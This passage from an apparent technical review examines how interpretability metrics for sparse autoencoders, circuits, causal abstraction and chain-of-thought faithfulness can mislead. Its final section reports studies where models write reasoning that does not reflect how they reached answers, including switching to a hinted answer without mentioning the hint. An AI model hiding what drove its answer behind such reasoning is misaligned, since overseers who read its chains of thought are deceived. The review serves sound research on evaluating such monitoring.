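
At the largest setting, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. TPP had the opposite pattern, with no correlation at the usual setting of ten. TPP also correlated better with SAE quality when the test used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, which suggests that it was measuring something other than how well SAEs isolate the features they have learned.

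These results are a reason not to compare SAEs by either score, and Chanin recommends avoiding both. They also weaken earlier comparisons that relied on these scores, such as the one in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. TPP and SCR did collapse when Chanin shuffled the decoder, so they can detect a badly damaged SAE, but they may still be useless for choosing between two working ones. The drop in TPP is less certain, since the original SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029.

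### Which scores held up

The 113-dataset probing suite did best in the audit. Its scores barely changed between seeds, rose during training and separated SAE designs better than any other measure except reconstruction. The original sparse probing test uses only five datasets, which partly explains why it is noisier. In the artificial data, sparse probing tracked the true directions fairly well, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 for features the SAEs could have learned.

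On the artificial data, however, the probing test couldn't distinguish good SAEs from better ones. A probe using 16 latents was more than 99% accurate on single features for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Shuffling the decoder also leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't show whether a latent's direction is right. As with the probes that Hewitt and Liang checked using random labels, success at reading a concept doesn't show that the network uses it.

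RAVEL also had little noise and fell sharply with a shuffled decoder. But soft-frozen SAEs matched trained ones on it, and in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B it barely separated the trained SAE (0.512) from the one with a frozen decoder (0.493). Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, but the experiment with 3,200 features shows that measuring reconstruction precisely can reveal little about whether an SAE has found the right features.

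Some newer scores use existing human labels instead of autointerp's language-model judge. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for image models using photographs labelled with their contents, such as the colours and patterns of birds. For each label, they looked for a latent, or a group of up to three, that fires on images with that label and not on others. The matching score is the average F1.

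A large dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match, and the scores of untrained SAEs did rise with dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score:

adjusted score = matching score of the trained SAE − matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size

They also made pairs of images that differ in one labelled respect, for instance by using an image generator to give a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast. Latents matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The perturbation score is the average change in the latents that should switch on minus the average change in those that should switch off. If "spotted" switches on in 60% of pairs and "plain" switches off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.60 − (−0.50) = 1.10.

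Both scores fell clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and the perturbation score dropped to nearly zero. Three existing measures were worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from these replacements. The first, the similarity among a latent's top images, hardly changed. The second, which uses a predictor trained to relate latents to labels, failed on birds but not on everyday scenes. The third, how well the SAE preserves the similarities between images, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

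The perturbation score also catches errors that matching misses. For TopK SAEs on birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs had latents that coincided with the labels but didn't respond properly when the labelled feature changed.

These results are encouraging, but an entirely untrained SAE is a weak baseline. Klotz and colleagues did not test the partly frozen baselines that nearly matched trained SAEs on other scores. Their method also can't credit a latent for a concept that nobody labelled, which seriously limits its use for finding unexpected behaviour. The work covers only image models, and a blind recheck suggests that about 10% of the edited bird pairs that nobody had inspected by hand were faulty.

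### What synthetic features cannot settle

Artificial data is better at exposing a bad score, as it did when SCR penalized a perfect SAE, than at validating a good one, because the experimenter has to assume what features are like. Both sets of artificial data consist of sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure that SAEs are designed to find. If real networks store some information differently, a score could pass every test on artificial data and still be misleading on a language model.

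The correlation between SCR and true quality also depended on the details of the artificial data, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the features fired or how much their strength varied. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, but a score that depends so heavily on feature frequency is hard to trust when nobody knows the real frequencies. TopK's large lead in the experiment with 3,200 features also didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

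Autointerp and RAVEL scores can't be tested on artificial features that are only lists of numbers, because autointerp needs text for a language model to describe and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change.

Even when all the true features are known, researchers must decide what counts as finding one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports an artificial case in which groups of latents together captured the true features, although no single latent aligned with any of them. Under a test that matches each true feature to its closest latent, this would be a failure. Korznikov and colleagues defend this strict standard because researchers label, steer and edit latents one at a time. An analyst who relies on a single latent for a warning needs that latent to be accurate, even if the group as a whole captures the feature.

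## Circuit and causal alignment scores that depend on the experimenter's choices

A latent represents one piece of a network's computation. To explain how a network performs a whole task, researchers look for a circuit, the part of the network that they claim performs it. They usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the network can still do the task.

### The indirect object identification circuit

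The most studied circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit in 2023, concluded that the model finds the two names, detects the repeated one and predicts the other. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, perform most of this computation.

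Wang and colleagues scored the circuit using logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

logit difference recovered = 100 × (F(correct) − F(incorrect)) / (M(correct) − M(incorrect))

Here M(correct) and M(incorrect) are the full model's logits for "Mary" and "John", and the F values are the same logits after the ablation. A score of 100% means that the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by as much in the circuit as in the full model. At 0% the circuit's two logits are equal, and below 0% the logit for "John" is higher.

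The ablation replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over prompts such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name appears twice in these prompts, so the averages carry no information about which name to repeat. The circuit scored 87%.

### The same circuit under other tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test.

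- **Nodes or edges.** Replacing a node, such as a head's output, changes what every later component receives. Replacing an edge changes only what one later component receives. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but ablated nodes. Ablating edges gave much higher scores.
- **Mean or resampled values.** Activations from a single other prompt gave lower scores than averages did, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
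- **Token positions.** The circuit specifies where in the sentence each component matters. Ignoring those positions in the test lowered the scores.

Some combinations put the score below 0% and others above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. A score above 100% is no better than 87%, because it means the parts outside the circuit were, on balance, weakening the model's preference for the right name, and a complete account of the behaviour would have to include them.

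Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause (BABA prompts) than when it came second (ABBA prompts). In this notation, from Miller and colleagues, the last letter is the answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for all four circuits that an algorithm found in GPT-2, each from a different kind of prompt. Even the circuit found on ABBA prompts scored −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts.

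A circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays shows how the choice of inserted activations can change what a score measures. Ablating the whole model with averaged activations reduced it to guessing, at about 33% correct. With activations from a prompt about another athlete, both the ablated model and the circuit scored 0%. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the inserted activations pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers who found this circuit were looking for where recall happens and never claimed that it was complete, so the 0% score doesn't refute their claims.

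Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven earlier studies had used the same method. Readers therefore can't compare a score of 87% in one paper with 80% in another.

### Averages and percentages

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose a test has two prompts:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
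| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | |

Averaging the logit differences before taking the percentage gives 2.25/2.25, or 100%, while taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 187.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores for the real circuit.

The 100% in this example is also misleading, because the circuit doesn't match the full model on either prompt. The real circuit's scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model barely preferred either name on those prompts and the formula divided by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

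*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a stricter measure, based on whether the circuit and the full model choose the same next token. This avoids dividing by small numbers, but it ignores how much higher the model scores its chosen token than the alternatives.

### A model whose algorithm is known

Testing ablations on a network with a known circuit might show which one is right. Miller and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Their X-Proportion model computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

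One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head. The only thing the head uses from it is each letter's position, and whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Replacing its values with zeros destroys the position information and breaks the model, so the edge belongs to the circuit.
- Replacing them with values from another input changes nothing the model uses, because the third letter is third in every input. The edge can therefore be left out.

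Both answers are correct. Experimenters should use zero ablation if they count working out positions as part of the task, and resample ablation if they take the positions for granted. For GPT-2 Small, zero ablation would add to the circuit whatever leads the model to predict a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that information because all the prompts call for a name.

Even a ground-truth test can go wrong. Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms on two compiled models. The algorithms replaced activations with resampled values, but the answer key assumed they were replaced with zeros, and none of the three fully recovered the supposed circuit. Miller and colleagues corrected the answer key and adapted two of the algorithms to work with edges, and all three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

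### Circuits found on different data

A discovered circuit can change with the sample of prompts even when the ablation is specified. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) therefore treats the circuit as a statistical estimate. A typical algorithm estimates how much each edge matters on each prompt, averages over the prompts, and keeps the edges above some cut-off. An edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when the researchers calculate it exactly, and small fluctuations can move an edge across the cut-off and so into or out of the circuit. The exact calculations cover only two tasks in GPT-2 Small. The analysis also counts all edges equally, so a stable core may exist even if other edges change.

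*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measures how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts used to find it. It draws four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool of about 10,000, finds a circuit on each, and computes the intersection over union of the edges in each pair of circuits. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 would score 60/140, or 0.43. The paper's new method gives more overlap than a popular existing one at similar faithfulness, which makes it more reliable, but a method could also pick the same wrong edges every time. The paper also finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so a circuit found on a mixture of templates may not describe what the model does on any of them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can change a circuit markedly, and proposes a discovery method with stability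 guarantees.

A highly faithful circuit isn't necessarily the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it "strong non-uniqueness" when two circuits that share few edges both preserve the model's performance. In such cases, an auditor who has found one faithful circuit can't assume that disabling it will disable the behaviour.

*Query Circuits* (2025) reports that random circuits score about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice tests, where one might expect 0. A circuit that scores 0.25 on these tests is therefore only about 0.05 to 0.15 above the random baseline.

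Some circuits do carry over to new data. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) finds a circuit for answering questions from a supplied passage. Ablating it lowered accuracy on three other question-answering datasets more than ablating a random circuit did. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) locates a circuit on sums written in digits and measures whether the model also uses it on sums written in words. Models almost always got the verbal sum wrong when they didn't use the circuit, and sometimes even when they did. This is better evidence than another faithfulness score because the circuit predicts errors on sums that researchers hadn't used to find it.

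### Interchange interventions

A circuit shows which components matter, but a researcher may also want to know what they compute. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm by using interchange interventions, which copy an intermediate result from the network's run on one input into its run on another.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of letters and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, does the same for the right pair, and then compares the two results.

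1. The base input is A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. The source input is D, E, F, F. Its left pair doesn't match.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base's left result with the source's. Now neither pair matches, so the answer becomes "yes".
4. In the network, copy over the activations that supposedly hold the left result, and see whether its answer also becomes "yes".

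Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

Researchers rarely find a result like "the left pair matches" in a single neuron, so they use an alignment map, which converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains the map so that the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The original version allows only rotations of the activation space, a kind of linear map.

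### Fitting any algorithm to a network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
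3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to match the steps of the algorithm in order.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. The second means that the activations always identify the input, so a flexible enough map can identify both inputs in a swap and look up the answer the algorithm would give. The third means that some activations make the network give that answer, and the map can convert the swapped coordinates into those activations. The map then computes the algorithm's answer itself, much as a large probe can memorise the labels it is supposed to find.

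The fifth condition excludes untrained networks, but in practice flexible maps fitted them too. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, using an algorithm that finds the repeated name and outputs the other. A flexible map reached near-perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. Accuracy was also high on the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task, though lower than on their randomly initialised versions. On the letter-pair task (with short lists of numbers in place of letters), the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on a randomly initialised network.

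An algorithm that copies the first item was harder to fit, scoring about 50% on the letter-pair task with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their maps were not flexible enough. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

### Restricting the map

The most obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps scored well only after the model had begun to learn the task, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout training. This result favours linear maps as a measure of what the model has learned. But restricting the map assumes that the network stores its intermediate results linearly, and other research has found information that networks seem to store nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss.

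Another response is to report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, as some researchers do for probes. Simpler maps became sufficient as the Pythia model trained, so the complexity a map needs carries information about the network. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

A third check is to test the map on new data. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the test prompts contained names that had not appeared in training, so its near-perfect scores depended on familiar names. This is a good reason to require unseen names, but passing would still be weak evidence if a map for a random network could pass too.

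*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes restricting which algorithms researchers test by taking hypotheses from established rules of grammar and sound. This would stop researchers from testing arbitrary algorithms until one fits, but a flexible map between algorithm and network could still fit a sensible algorithm to a network that doesn't use it.

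### Patching a dormant pathway

Linear methods can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that copy activations along a single direction v (of length 1):

patched activation = base + (v · source − v · base) × v

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

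The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal from input to output.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as it should be. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2·2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally inactive. Judged by its effect on the output, this direction is as good as the third unit, which carries the signal.

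Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search on an MLP layer, a block that processes each token separately, to find a direction for the position of the repeated name. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name (above 100%, the preference reverses) and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

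| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Switched answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output weights cancel, so it can't affect anything by itself. Removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect, as expected from the small example. The residual stream direction, whose disconnected part is the part that three heads important to the task can't read, passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, much as Sutter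 and colleagues later did with whole random networks.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" found similar directions for facts. Patching one of these directions could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in a layer where patching the whole activation did almost nothing. This may explain why some methods for editing a model's knowledge work on layers that don't seem to store the fact.

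### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the check to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. That direction also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part gave an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full patch. Only 20% of the effect remained, so the check would reject the correct direction.

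That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened version, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Rescaling restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss worse. The misleading direction then also passes, because the network has only one output and the two directions have the same connected part. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one. Neither version of the check works in this network, so the small example can't show whether the check is sound in GPT-2.

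Wu and colleagues also make a broader point that doesn't depend on this calculation. Activations vary in many ways as the input changes, and later layers ignore some of that variation, so a direction that describes the network well may have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the small network's coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the correct one. They consider the real cases different because many MLP layers seem to contain such directions, and they find it implausible that all of those layers represent the same information in pathways that happen to cancel.

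The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found nothing, because the patch switched 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues cite the 46.7% for the same patch, arguing that several components contribute to the answer and that three with effects that large would change it. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published.

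### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check, which is to compare a learned direction with a patch of the entire activation. They prove that the effects of perpendicular directions approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the small network, the sum is exact:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4.
- (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4.
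- (0, 0, 1) raises it by 4.

The total is 4, the effect of replacing everything. The misleading direction has an effect only because the patch leaves out the direction that normally cancels it.

A search that rewards large effects can go further. If Δ is the difference between the source and base activations, and w is how strongly the output responds to each unit, the largest effect of any single direction is

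½ · (w · Δ + ‖w‖ · ‖Δ‖)

Here that is ½ · (4 + 12.65), or about 8.3. Patching along that direction would give an output of 9.3, although neither input produces an output above 5.

Many published scores exceed those from patching the whole state. On the CausalGym benchmark, for example, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions just before the output of fourteen models. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of replacing the whole input. A higher score is therefore not evidence that a method has isolated a concept better.

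A direction isn't necessarily wrong because it has a larger effect than the whole activation it belongs to. The residual stream direction in GPT-2 Small also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), but Makelov and colleagues had other evidence for it. For example, it closely matched the direction that later heads use to choose between the names.

### Linking unrelated directions

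The misleading directions in these examples rely on a part of the activation that the network ignores or rarely uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that misleading directions can arise without such a part. If one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, a linear map can connect them, whether or not the network does.

One demonstration used a rule that English doesn't have, in which "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". A language model represents both gender and verb number, so a map linking the two made Pythia-1B behave under intervention as if it followed the rule. The map was a rotation plus a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

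The same kind of map also supported a more plausible hypothesis, that the model adds two numbers by adding the ones digits, noting whether to carry a 1, and then adding the tens digits. If a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the sum 27 + 64 and copies in "no carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should change from 91 to 81. The map produced such changes with high accuracy. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues ablated the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Ablating two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1%.

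The ablation result is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama doesn't use those dimensions to carry, because models can sometimes compensate for an ablation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also trained maps that used the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no algorithm for carrying would do.

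## Chain-of-thought faithfulness scores that track accuracy and wording

A language model can also write out its reasoning in words, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). Given the sum 27 + 64, it might write that 7 and 4 make 11, that the 1 carries, and that the total is 91. CoT often makes answers more accurate, and because anyone can read it, people can easily take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), about a quarter of the papers it reviewed explicitly treat CoT as an interpretability technique.

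But the model may have reached 91 before writing anything, or by a route it never wrote down. Nobody can observe that route directly, so most CoT faithfulness metrics measure how changing the question or the chain affects the answer.

### Whether the model needs its reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave eight multiple-choice tests to a model with 175 billion parameters and altered its chains in four ways:

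- **Early answering** cuts the chain off after each sentence and asks for an answer.
- **Adding mistakes** replaces one sentence with a wrong version and lets the model continue from there.
- **Filler tokens** replaces the whole chain with dots.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the chain.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. With 20% in place of 24% in its chain of thought, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. On that question, at least, its answer depended on its written reasoning.

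Models given dots in place of a chain of thought were no more accurate than models given no chain, and paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals. The benefit therefore didn't come from extra computing time alone, or from a code hidden in the wording.

For early answering and added mistakes, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the altered chain led to the original answer and measured the area over the curve. A large area means the answer depends heavily on the chain.

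| Test | Accuracy without CoT | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| School science, hard (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
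| School science, easy (ARC Easy) | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The faithfulness scores fall almost in step as accuracy without CoT rises. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies on its reasoning more when it can't do the task without it. That is probably right, but it concerns whether the model needs its reasoning, not whether that reasoning is faithful. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out correct working without needing it. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the answer is settled can be faithful, and that they have no separate way to check how the model really reasons.

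Tests that add a mistake to the reasoning also misclassify a model that notices the mistake and corrects it in the next sentence, because the model will keep its answer and so count as ignoring its reasoning.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a cheaper score:

unfaithfulness = share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without CoT

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

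Accuracy puts a floor under this score. Two correct answers to the same multiple-choice question must be the same answer, so

unfaithfulness ≥ accuracy without CoT + accuracy with CoT − 1

The large model answered 96% of ARC Easy questions correctly both with and without a chain of thought. At least 92% of its answers therefore had to be the same in both conditions, regardless of how it reasoned or what it wrote.

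### Correcting for a favourite letter

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) applied the same-answer score to three families of openly available models and found a different distortion among the least capable ones. The smallest model, Pythia DPO with 70 million parameters, got only 22.8% of ARC Easy right, about what guessing would give. It gave the same answer with and without CoT every time, apparently because it kept choosing the same letter, so its reasoning was scored as unfaithful as possible.

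Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how often a model repeats a letter for no good reason:

normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same with CoT) / (share of letters that stay the same, without CoT, when the options are shuffled)

A straight-line fit to accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the raw score (R² = 0.025) and 74% of the variation in the normalised score (R² = 0.74). The raw score did not show this relationship because both the strongest and the weakest models seldom changed their answers.

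Part of this strong relationship comes from the formula itself. Suppose each question has four options, and the shuffle is equally likely to put the correct one in any of the four positions.

| Model | Same answer with CoT | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, with or without CoT | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Always picks "A" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses both times | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

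The perfect model picks the correct option wherever it appears, so it repeats the same letter only a quarter of the time. Dividing by 0.25 gives it the worst score in the table, although the calculation does not depend on the content of its chains of thought.

Now take a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its answers match with probability k + (1 − k)/4, and it still repeats its letter a quarter of the time, so

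normalised score = (k + (1 − k)/4) / (1/4) = 1 + 3k

Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, or (1 + 3k)/4, so the normalised score is four times the accuracy. If k is 0.6, the accuracy is 0.70 and the score is 2.8. Across a set of such models, the R² between accuracy and score would be 1 even if some wrote honest explanations and others wrote nonsense.

A model that guesses without CoT but is always right with it would score only 1, despite its perfect accuracy. So the 0.74 also depends on which models Bentham and colleagues tested. CoT made little difference to many of them. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, answered 92.35% of ARC Easy questions correctly without CoT and 91.80% with it. Models that gained more from their reasoning would have weakened the correlation.

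Bentham and colleagues also shuffled the options between the two conditions, which removes the favourite-letter problem without any division. On ARC Challenge, the small Pythia model's score fell from 99.6% to 23.0%, while the largest Llama 2 model's only fell from 76.4% to 75.2%. R² with accuracy rose to 0.862. Some of this relationship is again automatic, because if a model answers each question either correctly every time or at random, its share of matching answers equals its accuracy.

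Lanham and colleagues' finding about large models may still be true, but this score is poor evidence for it, because a capable model will give the same answer with and without its chain of thought if it gets the question right both times.

### Step removal against human labels

Scores for whole models are also little help in deciding whether to trust a particular chain. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *FaithCoT-Bench* to assess individual chains, using over 1,000 from four models answering questions on logic, facts, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the subject.

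The experts looked for signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations. They read the text but couldn't see the computation behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness therefore applies, however well the two agreed.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used these labels to test several metrics. One of them, step removal, deletes the steps of a chain one at a time and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer:

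score = (1/T) · Σ |P(answer | full chain) − P(answer | chain without step i)|, with i running from 1 to T

T is the number of steps. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain, because the answer depends on more of what the model wrote. The table gives each signal's AUROC for telling faithful from unfaithful chains among 633 from two open models, using the signal in its intended direction.

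| Signal | All chains | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | n/a | n/a |
| Language-model judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Step removal did worse than guessing, scoring the unfaithful chain higher in about 65% of pairs. Assuming that chains with wrong answers are unfaithful worked much better, but that rule requires knowing the right answers.

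The 0.696 reflects how the labels divide. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is half of 1 plus the difference between two rates, and in the full released data those rates are:

- 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains, or 69%, end in wrong answers.
- 281 of the 963 faithful chains, or 29%, end in wrong answers.

That gives (1 + 0.69 − 0.29)/2, or 0.70. Any metric that detects errors will therefore appear to detect unfaithfulness. The link is weaker in Shen and colleagues' own paper, where 204 of 389 unfaithful chains and 189 of 794 faithful ones end in wrong answers, which would give an AUROC of 0.64.

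Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may also have judged a chain more harshly when they could see that it led to a wrong answer. Splitting the chains by correctness removes the difference in error rates, but it can't remove every bias in the labels.

Among wrong answers, none of the automatic metrics, including step removal, detectably beat chance at separating honest mistakes from unfaithful chains. Most of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers. The margins of error were wide enough that a modest ability could have gone unnoticed.

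The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the question, the options and the chain, but not the correct answer. Its AUROC on all 1,303 labelled chains was 0.782, compared with 0.703 for wrongness alone. It also did worse on wrong answers than on right ones (0.679 against 0.830), but stayed above chance. The judge had the best result in the comparison, but it and the experts both assessed the same text for signs of unfaithfulness, so some of their agreement may come from the shared method, as with Campbell and Fiske's schoolchildren.

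### Why genuine reasoning gets the lower score

Angdembay and colleagues attribute the reversal to what a model can do when a step is missing. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer to each of two problems, and each chain has three steps.

- It can solve the first problem. When a step disappears, it works out the missing part from the rest, and its confidence falls only to 0.90, 0.93 or 0.95, depending on the step. The score is (0.05 + 0.02 + 0)/3, or about 0.02.
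- It can't solve the second, and its chain is a justification for an answer it picked up elsewhere. Without the full argument, its confidence falls to 0.60, 0.50 or 0.70. The score is (0.35 + 0.45 + 0.25)/3, or 0.35.

The justification then gets a far higher faithfulness score from step removal than the real solution does. The averages fit this account. Among chains with right answers, the faithful ones averaged 0.230 and those the experts considered after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues didn't directly check whether the models were reconstructing missing steps.

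This metric has the same problem as the same-answer score. Both measure how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and a capable model depends on it less.

Angdembay and colleagues looked for the reversal again in chains whose labels didn't come from human readers. They took problems a model had got wrong, asked them again with a hint giving the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is B", and kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with chains from problems the model had solved unaided. Step removal scored 0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251 for a Qwen model, again below chance.

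As Angdembay and colleagues point out, this test shows the same mechanism again more than it independently confirms the result. The "genuine" chains come from problems the model could already solve, where deleting a step should matter least. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because the models solved 59% of the problems on which they had switched answers when asked once more without a hint, so many of the switches may have been luck. They also cite concurrent work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), who found AUROCs below 0.5 for related metrics when they constructed the ground truth themselves.

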